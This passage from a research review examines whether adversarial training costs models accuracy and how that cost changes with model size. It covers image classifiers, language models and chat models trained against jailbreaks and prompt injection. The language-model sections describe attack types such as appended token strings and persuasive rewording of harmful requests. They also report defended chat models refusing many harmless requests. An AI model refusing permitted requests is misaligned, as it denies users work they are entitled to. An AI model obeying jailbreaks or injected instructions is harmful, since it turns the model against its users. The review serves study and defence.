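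The attack therefore has to be close to the best possible one for each network, and using the same number of steps at every size does not ensure this. Researchers can look for signs that an attack is too weak. Kira and colleagues made four checks on SuperVLAD. Two attack methods agreed to within 0.4 points at 4/255. On one test set, using five times as many steps or three fresh starts made no difference. Accuracy never rose when the attacker had a larger budget, and it fell to zero at about 32/255. They did not try attacks that work without the model's gradients. AutoAttack includes such an attack because misleading gradients can make gradient-based attacks fail.

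Unusual designs need to be tested with attacks made for them. In MixedNUTS, rounding the standard network's answer leaves an attacker no gradient to follow through that part of the system. An off-the-shelf attack could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to avoid this problem.

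## Do language models show the same pattern?

An image classifier has a single clean accuracy because each test picture has one correct label. A chatbot has no equivalent measure because it answers exam questions, writes code, follows instructions and declines some requests. Training it to withstand adversarial text can make it worse at some of these tasks but not others.

Hostile text comes mainly in two forms. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Training a model to resist either can lower its benchmark scores or make it refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Developers can instead filter the model's inputs and outputs without retraining it, but *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) notes that this often adds a lot of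 compute to each answer. That makes answers slower and more expensive.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter for Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta. One version of the defence cut the average success rate of harmful prompts from 5% to zero, and average accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by only 1.1 points. But the defended model answered just 65% of 40 harmless questions, all of which the original had answered. The paper's overall usefulness score, which averages this refusal test with the three benchmarks, fell by 9.6 points.

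### Language models as classifiers

The largest study of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly avoids this problem by turning language models into classifiers. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, and models from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

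The models did six classification tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Every attack added a short string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to the end of the text. One attack chose the tokens at random, and two searched for tokens that would cause a mistake.

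Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the stronger search attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially, leaving out Qwen2.5 models above 7 billion parameters. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. They trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

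These are the clean accuracies before adversarial training. Each is the lowest from several training runs.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| More helpful conversation | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| More harmless conversation | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
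| Matching passwords | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
| Longer word | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

When the researchers trained Pythia models against the stronger search attack, models of every size kept or improved their clean accuracy, as an appendix shows with one curve for each size. Across all the experiments, including those with Qwen2.5, clean accuracy usually held steady or improved. Since even the smallest models had about zero loss in clean accuracy or a gain, there was no loss for larger models to reduce.

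These results don't prove that adversarial training leaves accuracy intact. The comparison is between each classifier before and after adversarial training, not with a classifier given the same amount of extra ordinary training. The smallest Pythia model was trained on 60,000 examples during its 60 adversarial rounds, as many as in its original fine-tuning, while the largest was trained on 5,000. If the extra training raised accuracy, it could have hidden a loss in the small models more than in the large ones. Each test set had 500 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point near 95% and 2 points near 60%.

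The protection was also narrow. When the attacker put the string at the start of the text instead of the end, no model resisted it reliably, whatever its size. In an earlier report from the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) suggest that larger models may learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. A spam filter could follow that rule and still read the rest of the email as well as before. An image classifier can't use a similar rule, because the attacker may alter every pixel.

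### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. Attack success falls fastest for the large models when plotted against rounds, and for the small models when plotted against compute.

The reversal happens because each round takes more compute on a larger model. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a round takes roughly 1,500 times as much compute. Even if the smallest model needed 12 times as many rounds, it would use less than 1% of the largest model's compute.

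According to Howe and Zając, the right axis depends on how the attacks are produced. If people have to write them by hand, examples are scarce and the large model's advantage is valuable. If a program can generate as many as the developer wants, compute is more likely to be the limit. Neither plot includes clean accuracy, so a model can be efficient on either axis and still become less useful.

### Why attack success rate is a relative measure

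For the classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. With *C* for clean accuracy and *R* for robust accuracy,

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{C-R}{C}$$

The attack success rate is the drop in accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy, so at the same rate a more accurate model loses more points. At a success rate of 20%, a model with 60% clean accuracy falls 12 points to 48%, while one with 95% falls 19 points to 76%.

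The attack success rate excludes inputs that the model already got wrong, because those mistakes could reflect a lack of ability rather than robustness. This is sensible, but it can hide differences between sizes when larger models start out more accurate. It hardly matters for spam, where every model starts near 99% accuracy. In the refusal task, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 55.6% of harmful requests before any attack and the largest refused 98.1%, so a 20% attack success rate would mean about 11 extra failures per hundred requests for the smallest model and about 20 for the largest.

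The 2024 report defined robustness as robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has 66.5% robust accuracy, while a model with 60% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has 48%. The first model has higher robust accuracy even though attacks on it succeed more often.

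### How much compute to give the attacker

A search attack runs the target model repeatedly, and each run takes more compute on a larger model. This is part of why large models look harder to attack when effort is measured in total operations. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that the compute needed for one kind of jailbreak grew only somewhat faster than the size of the target model.

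*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* instead divides the attacker's compute by the compute spent on pretraining, the model's initial training on large amounts of text. Pretraining a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. An attack that runs *T* tokens forward and backward through the model takes about 6*NT*, so its share is

$$\frac{6NT}{6ND}=\frac{T}{D}$$

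Model size cancels out when attack compute is expressed as a share of pretraining compute. Every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fixed number of attack steps is the same share at every size. For Qwen2.5, the researchers estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. The same number of steps is therefore about a 40% smaller share for the smallest model, so the comparison across Qwen2.5 sizes depends on whether attacks are measured in steps or as a share of pretraining compute.

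Measuring attack compute as a share of pretraining compute assumes that attackers' budgets grow with developers' budgets. An attacker with a fixed budget would get fewer steps against a larger model, so total operations are the better measure for that attacker.

In the spam experiments, at any given model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the compute used for attacks. Attacks needed more compute relative to defence as models grew, so the advantage might eventually pass to the defender, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

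### Points and proportions in Qwen3

Two studies from 2026 tested different sizes of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, on ordinary and altered inputs. The size comparisons did not include models trained to resist the alterations, and the alterations were not optimised against a particular model. The results are therefore attack drops only in a loose sense, and they cannot show how much robust training reduces accuracy. They do show how the trend with model size depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion.

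Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed how the text was divided into tokens. A model normally receives each word split in one standard way, but many other splits spell the same word. They chose among these at random, leaving the text itself unchanged. These are the results on MLQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in several languages:

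| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with standard tokens | 47.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Proportional drop | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Drop in points (approximate) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Error ratio (approximate) | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, and are approximate because Ghosh and Jyothi average over languages. As models grow, the drop shrinks as a proportion, stays the same in points and grows as an error ratio. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that larger models are modestly more robust, but this holds only when the drop is measured as a proportion.

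The results on MGSM, a set of maths problems, are easier to interpret. All three models scored 44% to 46% with standard tokens, and the drop with unusual tokens shrank from about 9.3 points in the smallest model to 7.3 in the largest, so every measure improved. On two multiple-choice tests, the 4B model often failed to follow instructions and scored higher with the unusual tokens, so those results can't support a trend across all three sizes.

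Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions tokenized in many different ways. Its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice science questions rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, an apparent gain of 3.5 points. But a copy fine-tuned for just as long on standard tokens reached 81.2%, and compared with that copy, the gain is only 0.6 points. They ran this experiment at only one model size.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to the prompts of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without distractions, the models averaged 58.4 and 58.8 over 11 tests. Irrelevant documents lowered the smaller model's average by 13.2 points, or 22.6%, and the larger model's by 8.9 points, or 15.2%. Misleading passages written for each question lowered the averages by 25.7 and 23.8 points. Because the models had nearly equal scores without distractions, comparing their drops in points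 or in percentages gives the same result.

Results on individual tests varied more. On a test of social bias, the misleading passages lowered the larger model's score by 31.6 points and the smaller one's by 20.4. Which model is larger is also debatable, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs less compute per token than the 4B model.

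### The alignment tax

The best-known evidence that a loss of accuracy caused by training can disappear as models grow comes from preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. (The two conversation tasks in the Pythia experiments use their data.) The small models became less accurate on standard language benchmarks, a loss they call an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when tested without worked examples and stayed about as accurate when given some.

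Because the effect changes from a loss to a gain, it can't be an artifact of the measurement scale. But it is only indirect evidence about robustness. Some of the preference data came from people trying to provoke harmful answers, but nobody ran an attack that searched for each model's weaknesses, as adversarial training does. The benchmark comparison also did not match the models by how well they resisted attack. The result shows that large models can learn new behaviour without losing old skills, but training them to resist a determined attacker could still weaken those skills.

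### Chat models trained against jailbreaks

Dékány and colleagues come closer to measuring the cost of robustness, because they tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 and 32 billion parameters before and after adversarial training. One method, CAT, slightly alters the numbers that represent a harmful request inside the model and trains the model to refuse anyway. Their own method, MixAT, does the same but also uses requests reworded to sound persuasive. The first three rows below give points lost relative to the undefended model of the same size:

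| | CAT, 14B | CAT, 32B | MixAT, 14B | MixAT, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 13.5 | 13.0 | 23.0 | 15.1 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 46.8 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 51.6 |
| Harmful requests on which at least one attack worked | 92.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

With MixAT, the larger model lost less on all three tests and was also more robust. With CAT, it refused harmless requests even more often than the smaller model did. XSTest has only 250 requests, so the difference between the two models' drops in score has a standard error of about 4.5 points from sampling alone. The larger model's drop was 7 points smaller with MixAT, which could easily be chance, and 10 points larger with CAT, which is a little over two standard errors.

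The loss here depends far more on whether it is measured by exam questions or refusals than on model size. The defenses barely lowered either model's MMLU score, but the defended models refused about half or more of the harmless requests. Model family matters too. MixAT lowered Zephyr-7B's XSTest score by 25 points and Llama3-8B's by 58, although the two models are about the same size.

Dékány and colleagues also trained both Qwen2.5 models only on the reworded requests. The loss on XSTest was 27.6 points at 14 billion parameters and 6.8 at 32 billion. The larger model lost less usefulness partly because it gained little protection. At least one attack worked on every harmful request put to it, compared with 85% of those put to the smaller model.

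It would be fairer to compare the two sizes at equal robustness, and another of their experiments suggests a way to do this with little extra compute. They stored the effect of adversarial training on Zephyr-7B as a separate set of weight changes, then scaled those changes up or down without retraining. Larger multiples made the model more robust but less useful, and beyond the original strength it refused many more harmless requests. Repeating this at several model sizes would show how each size trades usefulness for robustness.

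### Does over-refusal shrink with size?

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), over-refusal occurs because training a model to refuse a toxic prompt also affects its responses to prompts it processes similarly, including harmless ones that sound toxic. In the paper's experiments, safety training raised the refusal rate for these harmless prompts above 20% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. The two larger models resisted over 90% of attacks and the smallest only about 75%, so even if all three refused harmless prompts at similar rates, the smallest would be getting less protection in return.

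Results conflict across studies that compare sizes within a model family. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), training models to reason about whether a request is harmful before refusing it reduced false refusals more in the larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models than in the smaller ones. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 extra training against jailbreaks. Over-refusal rose sharply only in Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two larger models.

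Models can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the refusal rate on harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful ones. But these models were trained differently, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model, such as the one Dékány and colleagues found in Zephyr-7B.

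### Chat models trained against prompt injection

Early reports on the SecAlign training method described good protection against prompt injection with a negligible loss of usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to larger models, tested them more widely, and found substantial losses, especially on tasks that use software tools. They traced much of the loss to a flaw in the training data. The injected instruction always came at the end, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. This flaw makes the result weaker evidence that the loss grows with model size.

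When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 with a version of their method that kept this flaw, it completed only 15.5% of tool-use tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. When they placed about half the injections at the start, it completed 84.5%. Resisting injections is unlikely to have made the model 25 points better at ordinary tasks, so the fine-tuning probably also fixed some other weakness in the undefended model. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest loss with the corrected method was 2.7 points.

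More recent training against stronger attacks also seems to do little harm to a model's usefulness. In *SecPO* (2026), adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence to about a tenth of the rate against Meta-SecAlign. The average usefulness of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.9% to 47.5%, and that of Qwen3.6-27B also stayed close to its original level. The two models come from different families, so a small difference in how much usefulness they lost would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

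These small losses in usefulness may depend on how researchers measure it. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that models trained with SecAlign did much worse in several tests where worked examples came before the question. They were also worse at following instructions that came later in a conversation, while the undefended Llama-3.3-70B followed 97% to 100% of instructions throughout. The suggested cause is training on a narrow range of formats, which taught the models behavior that did not suit other formats.

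## Does a falling cost reach zero or level off?

In the most complete ImageNet series, by Salman and colleagues, the accuracy cost at a Euclidean budget of 3 fell from 16.7 points in ResNet-18 to 8.2 in WideResNet-50-4. As networks grow further, the cost could fall toward zero or level off at a positive value. Researchers can investigate this by fitting a formula to measured costs and finding its limit, or by working out in theory why robustness reduces accuracy.

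### How little three sizes reveal

The usual formula, $c_\infty+a\,N^{-\alpha}$, is a limit plus a term that falls as a power of model size, *N*. It has three unknowns, so three sizes are just enough to solve for them. If each model is larger than the last by the same multiple, the distance between the cost and its limit shrinks by the same factor at every step. For costs $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the limit is then

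$$c_\infty=\frac{c_1c_3-c_2^2}{c_1+c_3-2c_2}$$

Suppose the costs are 16.0, 12.8 and 10.24 points. Each is 80% of the one before, so the limit is zero. Small changes to the last cost give very different answers:

| Cost at the third size | Implied limit |
|---|---|
| 9.9 points | −18.1 points |
| 10.24 points | 0 |
| 10.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 11.0 points | 8.7 points |

A negative limit would mean that robust models become more accurate than standard ones once they are large enough. All four answers come from values of the third cost that differ by at most 1.1 points.

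When the limit is near zero, an error of 0.1 points in the third cost moves it by about 2.5 points, and the same error in the second cost moves it by about 4. If the three costs have equal and independent errors, the standard error of the limit is about 50 times theirs. Spacing the model sizes more widely by squaring the size multiple, for example from 3 to 9, reduces this factor to 13.

Real accuracy costs are no easier to extrapolate. The table below shows the formula fitted to the four costs from Salman and colleagues, with and without a limit.

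| Parameters | Measured cost | Fit with a limit of 6.1 points | Fit with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| 26 million | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| 69 million | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 223 million | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 10 billion | – | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The curve that levels off above zero appears to fit perfectly, but it has three adjustable constants and only four costs to fit. The curve that falls to zero misses by 0.3 to 0.6 points. If accuracy varies by 0.2 points between training runs, that variation and the sampling error from the test images together give each cost a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the data are also consistent with a limit of zero. The two curves would be about 3 points apart for a network with 10 billion parameters, if the same trend continued that far.

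Work on language models suggests that training more small models would not solve the problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a limit and power terms to the loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using 128 runs at each of four sizes. Fits to different samples agreed near the data but gave widely varying limits. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a fitted limit is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

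They also found that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If the same is true of adversarial training, equal tuning effort could leave the smallest robust model furthest from the best accuracy it could reach. In the example, raising the first cost from 16.0 to 16.4 points changes the limit from zero to 3.9.

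The formula can also produce a false limit. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) fitted it to simulated error curves whose true limit was zero. Depending on the curve's shape, the fitted limit made up from 1% to 98% of the error. On 117 published curves, a different three-parameter formula predicted held-out results about as accurately, so good predictions within the measured range don't show that a formula has the right limit.

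### A task where the cost cannot disappear

Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification task in which robustness always reduces accuracy. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and a set of weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is so small that a single weak feature is almost useless.

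Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so the accuracy cost of robustness is about 5 points.

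Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the budget is 2η or more. With *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound comes from inputs where the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, this happens mostly in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier should rely on the weak ones. Under attack, it happens mostly in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The two kinds of input look the same, so the classifier cannot get both right. Each point of clean accuracy it gives up can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

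More parameters or training data cannot lower the bound, because it applies to every possible classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of how the inputs are generated. A classifier with robust accuracy *R* must have a clean error of at least *R*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This minimum is 2.6 percentage points for a robust accuracy of 50% and 4 points for 76%. A plot of accuracy cost against model size would level off near these values, since the standard classifier makes almost no errors.

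*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) describes a similar limit in linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models. These transformers learned each new task from examples in their input. Under certain conditions, adversarial training reduced their clean accuracy even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

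In Kumano's tasks, the best standard classifier divides each feature's average signal by its variance, so it relies heavily on weak but steady features. The best robust classifier adds a constant to every variance before dividing, and the constant grows with the budget. For an invented task, let one feature have an average signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another a signal of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the formulas give:

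| Best classifier for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 98.7% | 50% |
| Attacked inputs | 89.0% | 80% |

The accuracy cost is almost 10 points, and adding layers can't remove it because each classifier is already the best possible for its purpose. But if the two features had the same variance, the constant would scale both weights equally, so the two classifiers would give the same answers and the cost would be zero. Whether the cost can reach zero therefore depends on the data.

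### When more data removes the cost

Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and found that the accuracy cost appeared only as the training sets grew. We would expect this if the cost persists with unlimited data, but the experiments can't confirm that it does, because even the full training sets are finite.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found instead that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. They suggest that the gap would disappear with infinite data.

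Both trends could be real, because the two experiments may have covered different parts of a curve that rises and then falls. Raghunathan and colleagues report that Min and colleagues proved, in simplified settings, that the gap under a weak attacker first widens with more data and then narrows to zero. Under an attacker strong enough to change the correct answers, the gap remains.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain the cost with a linear model that has more parameters than its data can determine. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true output equals the first of two features, and no training example involves either feature. Both weights are then 0. If one correctly labelled example is added in which both features are 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5.

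The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the second feature's variance is ten times that of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples in a similar way. One more example, involving only the second feature, would correct both weights, so adding data solves the problem, although adding parameters does not.

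Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. They trained a standard model, used it to label extra pictures, and then trained a robust model on both sets. They proved that in linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this removes the loss of clean accuracy entirely. With 500,000 extra pictures for CIFAR-10, it removed only part of it:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
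|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

When the standard and robust models are trained on the same images, the extra data reduces the accuracy cost from 7.9 points to 4.6 and the error ratio from 2.6 to 2.3. The first two rows match the accuracies Mądry and colleagues published for their wider network, so differences in code may account for some of the improvement.

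### When a more complex model removes the cost

The loss of accuracy can also come from using a model that is too simple. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks where this happens. In one, every input is a list of many numbers, each +1 or −1, and each number matches the label 51% of the time. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.5.

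A linear classifier can add up the numbers and answer with the sign of the total. With 100,000 numbers, the total is usually within several hundred of 2,000, with the correct sign, so the classifier is almost always right. But the attacker can shift the total by 50,000. A slightly more complex classifier rounds each number to the nearest of +1 and −1 before adding. This undoes every change the attacker made, so its accuracy cost is zero.

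Among linear classifiers that weight each number by either 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved a trade-off that holds for some constant γ:

$$\text{error under attack}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100%. Someone who tested only these classifiers could mistake this trade-off for a property of the task.

In a second construction, the first number in each input gives the label, but the attacker can erase it. The remaining numbers determine the label through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. A standard classifier needs only the first number, while a robust one has to compute the function. The accuracy cost can therefore reach zero only if the robust model is exponentially more complex than the standard one. A plot of cost against size could stay flat across every trainable size and fall to zero only at much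 larger sizes. Fitting the limit-plus-power-law formula to the flat part would give a limit above zero, even though the true limit is zero.

Nakkiran's tasks are artificial, and a real image classifier may not face anything as hard as the second one. Nakkiran argues from human vision that an accurate and robust classifier must exist for ordinary pictures, as do Raghunathan and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some tests, perhaps because machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is possible, but not that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best standard models.

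### When extra parameters make robustness worse

Neither explanation covers a network that grows while its training set stays the same size. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated what happens in this case for two-layer networks that predict a number and whose first layer stays at its random starting values. The error without an attacker was lowest with infinitely many parameters per training example, but adding parameters generally increased the error under attack. When the attacker's budget was large enough, the error under attack was higher than that of a model that always predicts zero.

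Hassani and Javanmard measured error under attack, not the loss of clean accuracy, but the two are connected. If larger networks are less robust, reaching the same robust accuracy may require giving up more clean accuracy as networks grow. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks, however, clean and robust accuracy both rose with depth, so Hassani and Javanmard's result may not carry over to networks in which every layer is trained.

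More recent theory is more favourable to larger models. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of linear transformers when the tasks shift in the worst possible way. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the network's width. Another part depends on the size of the shift and the number of examples in the input, and extra width does not reduce it. This bound also concerns error under attack rather than clean accuracy.

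### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions for the cost at a fixed level of robust accuracy:

| Source of the cost | Only the network grows | Network and data both grow |
|---|---|---|
| Useful features that an attacker can reverse | Levels off above zero | Levels off at the same height |
| Too little data | Levels off at a height set by the data | Falls towards zero |
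| Network too simple | Reaches zero, perhaps after a long flat stretch | Reaches zero, perhaps after a long flat stretch |
| Too many parameters per example | May rise again | Depends on the ratio of parameters to examples |

A single series of network sizes cannot separate the first three explanations, because all of them allow the curve to flatten. Researchers would need to train several sizes on several amounts of data, with a standard model for comparison at each combination. If the curve flattened at a lower level with more data, lack of data would be at least part of the cause. If the level did not change, they could try very different architectures, or an artificial dataset known to allow an accurate and robust classifier.

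The published results suggest that a lack of data partly explains the plateau on CIFAR-10. Extra width soon stopped helping there but kept helping on ImageNet, which has far more images, and robust self-training roughly halved the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, even without more parameters. But fragile features could also contribute, in which case more data would reduce the drop without eliminating it.

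Researchers should also fit the error ratio, since the cost in points can approach zero while the error ratio stays well above 1.

### How the budget sets the limit

In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, a smaller attack budget can remove the limit, so that one classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.015 instead of 0.06, each weak feature still points slightly towards the right label. The average of 10,000 weak features is then correct 93% of the time under attack, and the average of 40,000 equally informative ones is correct 99.9% of the time.

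Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more general result for two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier's complexity. They bounded the distance between the decision boundaries of the best robust classifier and the best possible standard classifier. This distance is at most proportional to the budget, ε, if the standard boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners.

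Morris and colleagues measured distance rather than accuracy, but a rough calculation connects the two. Close to the best standard boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary slightly causes few extra mistakes. Under their assumptions, moving it by a distance *w* reduces clean accuracy by an amount at most proportional to *w*². The upper limit on the loss is therefore proportional to ε² for a smooth boundary and to ε for one with corners. Halving ε would cut that limit to a quarter for a smooth boundary and to a half for one with corners.

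These results don't give a number for image classifiers, because the constants depend on the data. The guarantee for finite training sets also requires so many examples that, for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a budget of 8/255, even the low end of the range has almost 7,000 digits. That many examples is enough for the proof to work, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

The ImageNet costs are consistent with leveling off at a value that rises with the budget. Fitting the formula to the four network sizes from Salman and colleagues gives limits of about 1, 6 and 7 points at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The limits at the two larger budgets could be off by several points, and at a budget of 1, a curve that falls to zero fits the costs to within 0.15 points.

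A robustness test stops being fair once the attacker's budget is large enough to change an input's true label, because a classifier that keeps its original answer is then wrong. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows that, for linear classifiers, an attacker can change the true label of any input if the budget is too large for the number of input features.

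### A ceiling on robust accuracy

The cost may already level off at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times as much as their best model used. That model had 73.7% robust accuracy, so the ceiling is an uncertain estimate, extrapolated far beyond their results.

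To find out whether the ceiling was real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly or one person did so with high confidence. They judged 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

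The three people would average 90.46% over all 10,000 altered pictures if they classified the other 7,371 correctly, but nobody tested this. The attack targeted the network, so pictures designed to fool people could lower that average. But the people also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 pictures in unaltered form, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes. The match with the scaling law's 90% is encouraging but may partly be luck. With the invalid pictures removed, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human average to 96.46%.

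A ceiling on robust accuracy does not by itself keep the clean-accuracy cost above zero. Suppose an attacker can make a picture of a horse look like a deer. A classifier that labels the original "horse" and the altered version "deer" loses robust accuracy, because the correct label on the test is still "horse", but its clean accuracy is unaffected. For example, a standard model and its robust counterpart could both have 99% clean accuracy while the robust model has 90% robust accuracy. The cost would then be zero and the attack drop 9 points.

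Invalid pictures can still reduce clean accuracy through training. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks also create them during adversarial training, which then teaches the network to answer "horse" for a picture that looks like a deer. The network may then misclassify real pictures of deer that are similar enough. The size of the loss depends on how often an altered picture of one class resembles a real picture of another, which the human test did not measure.
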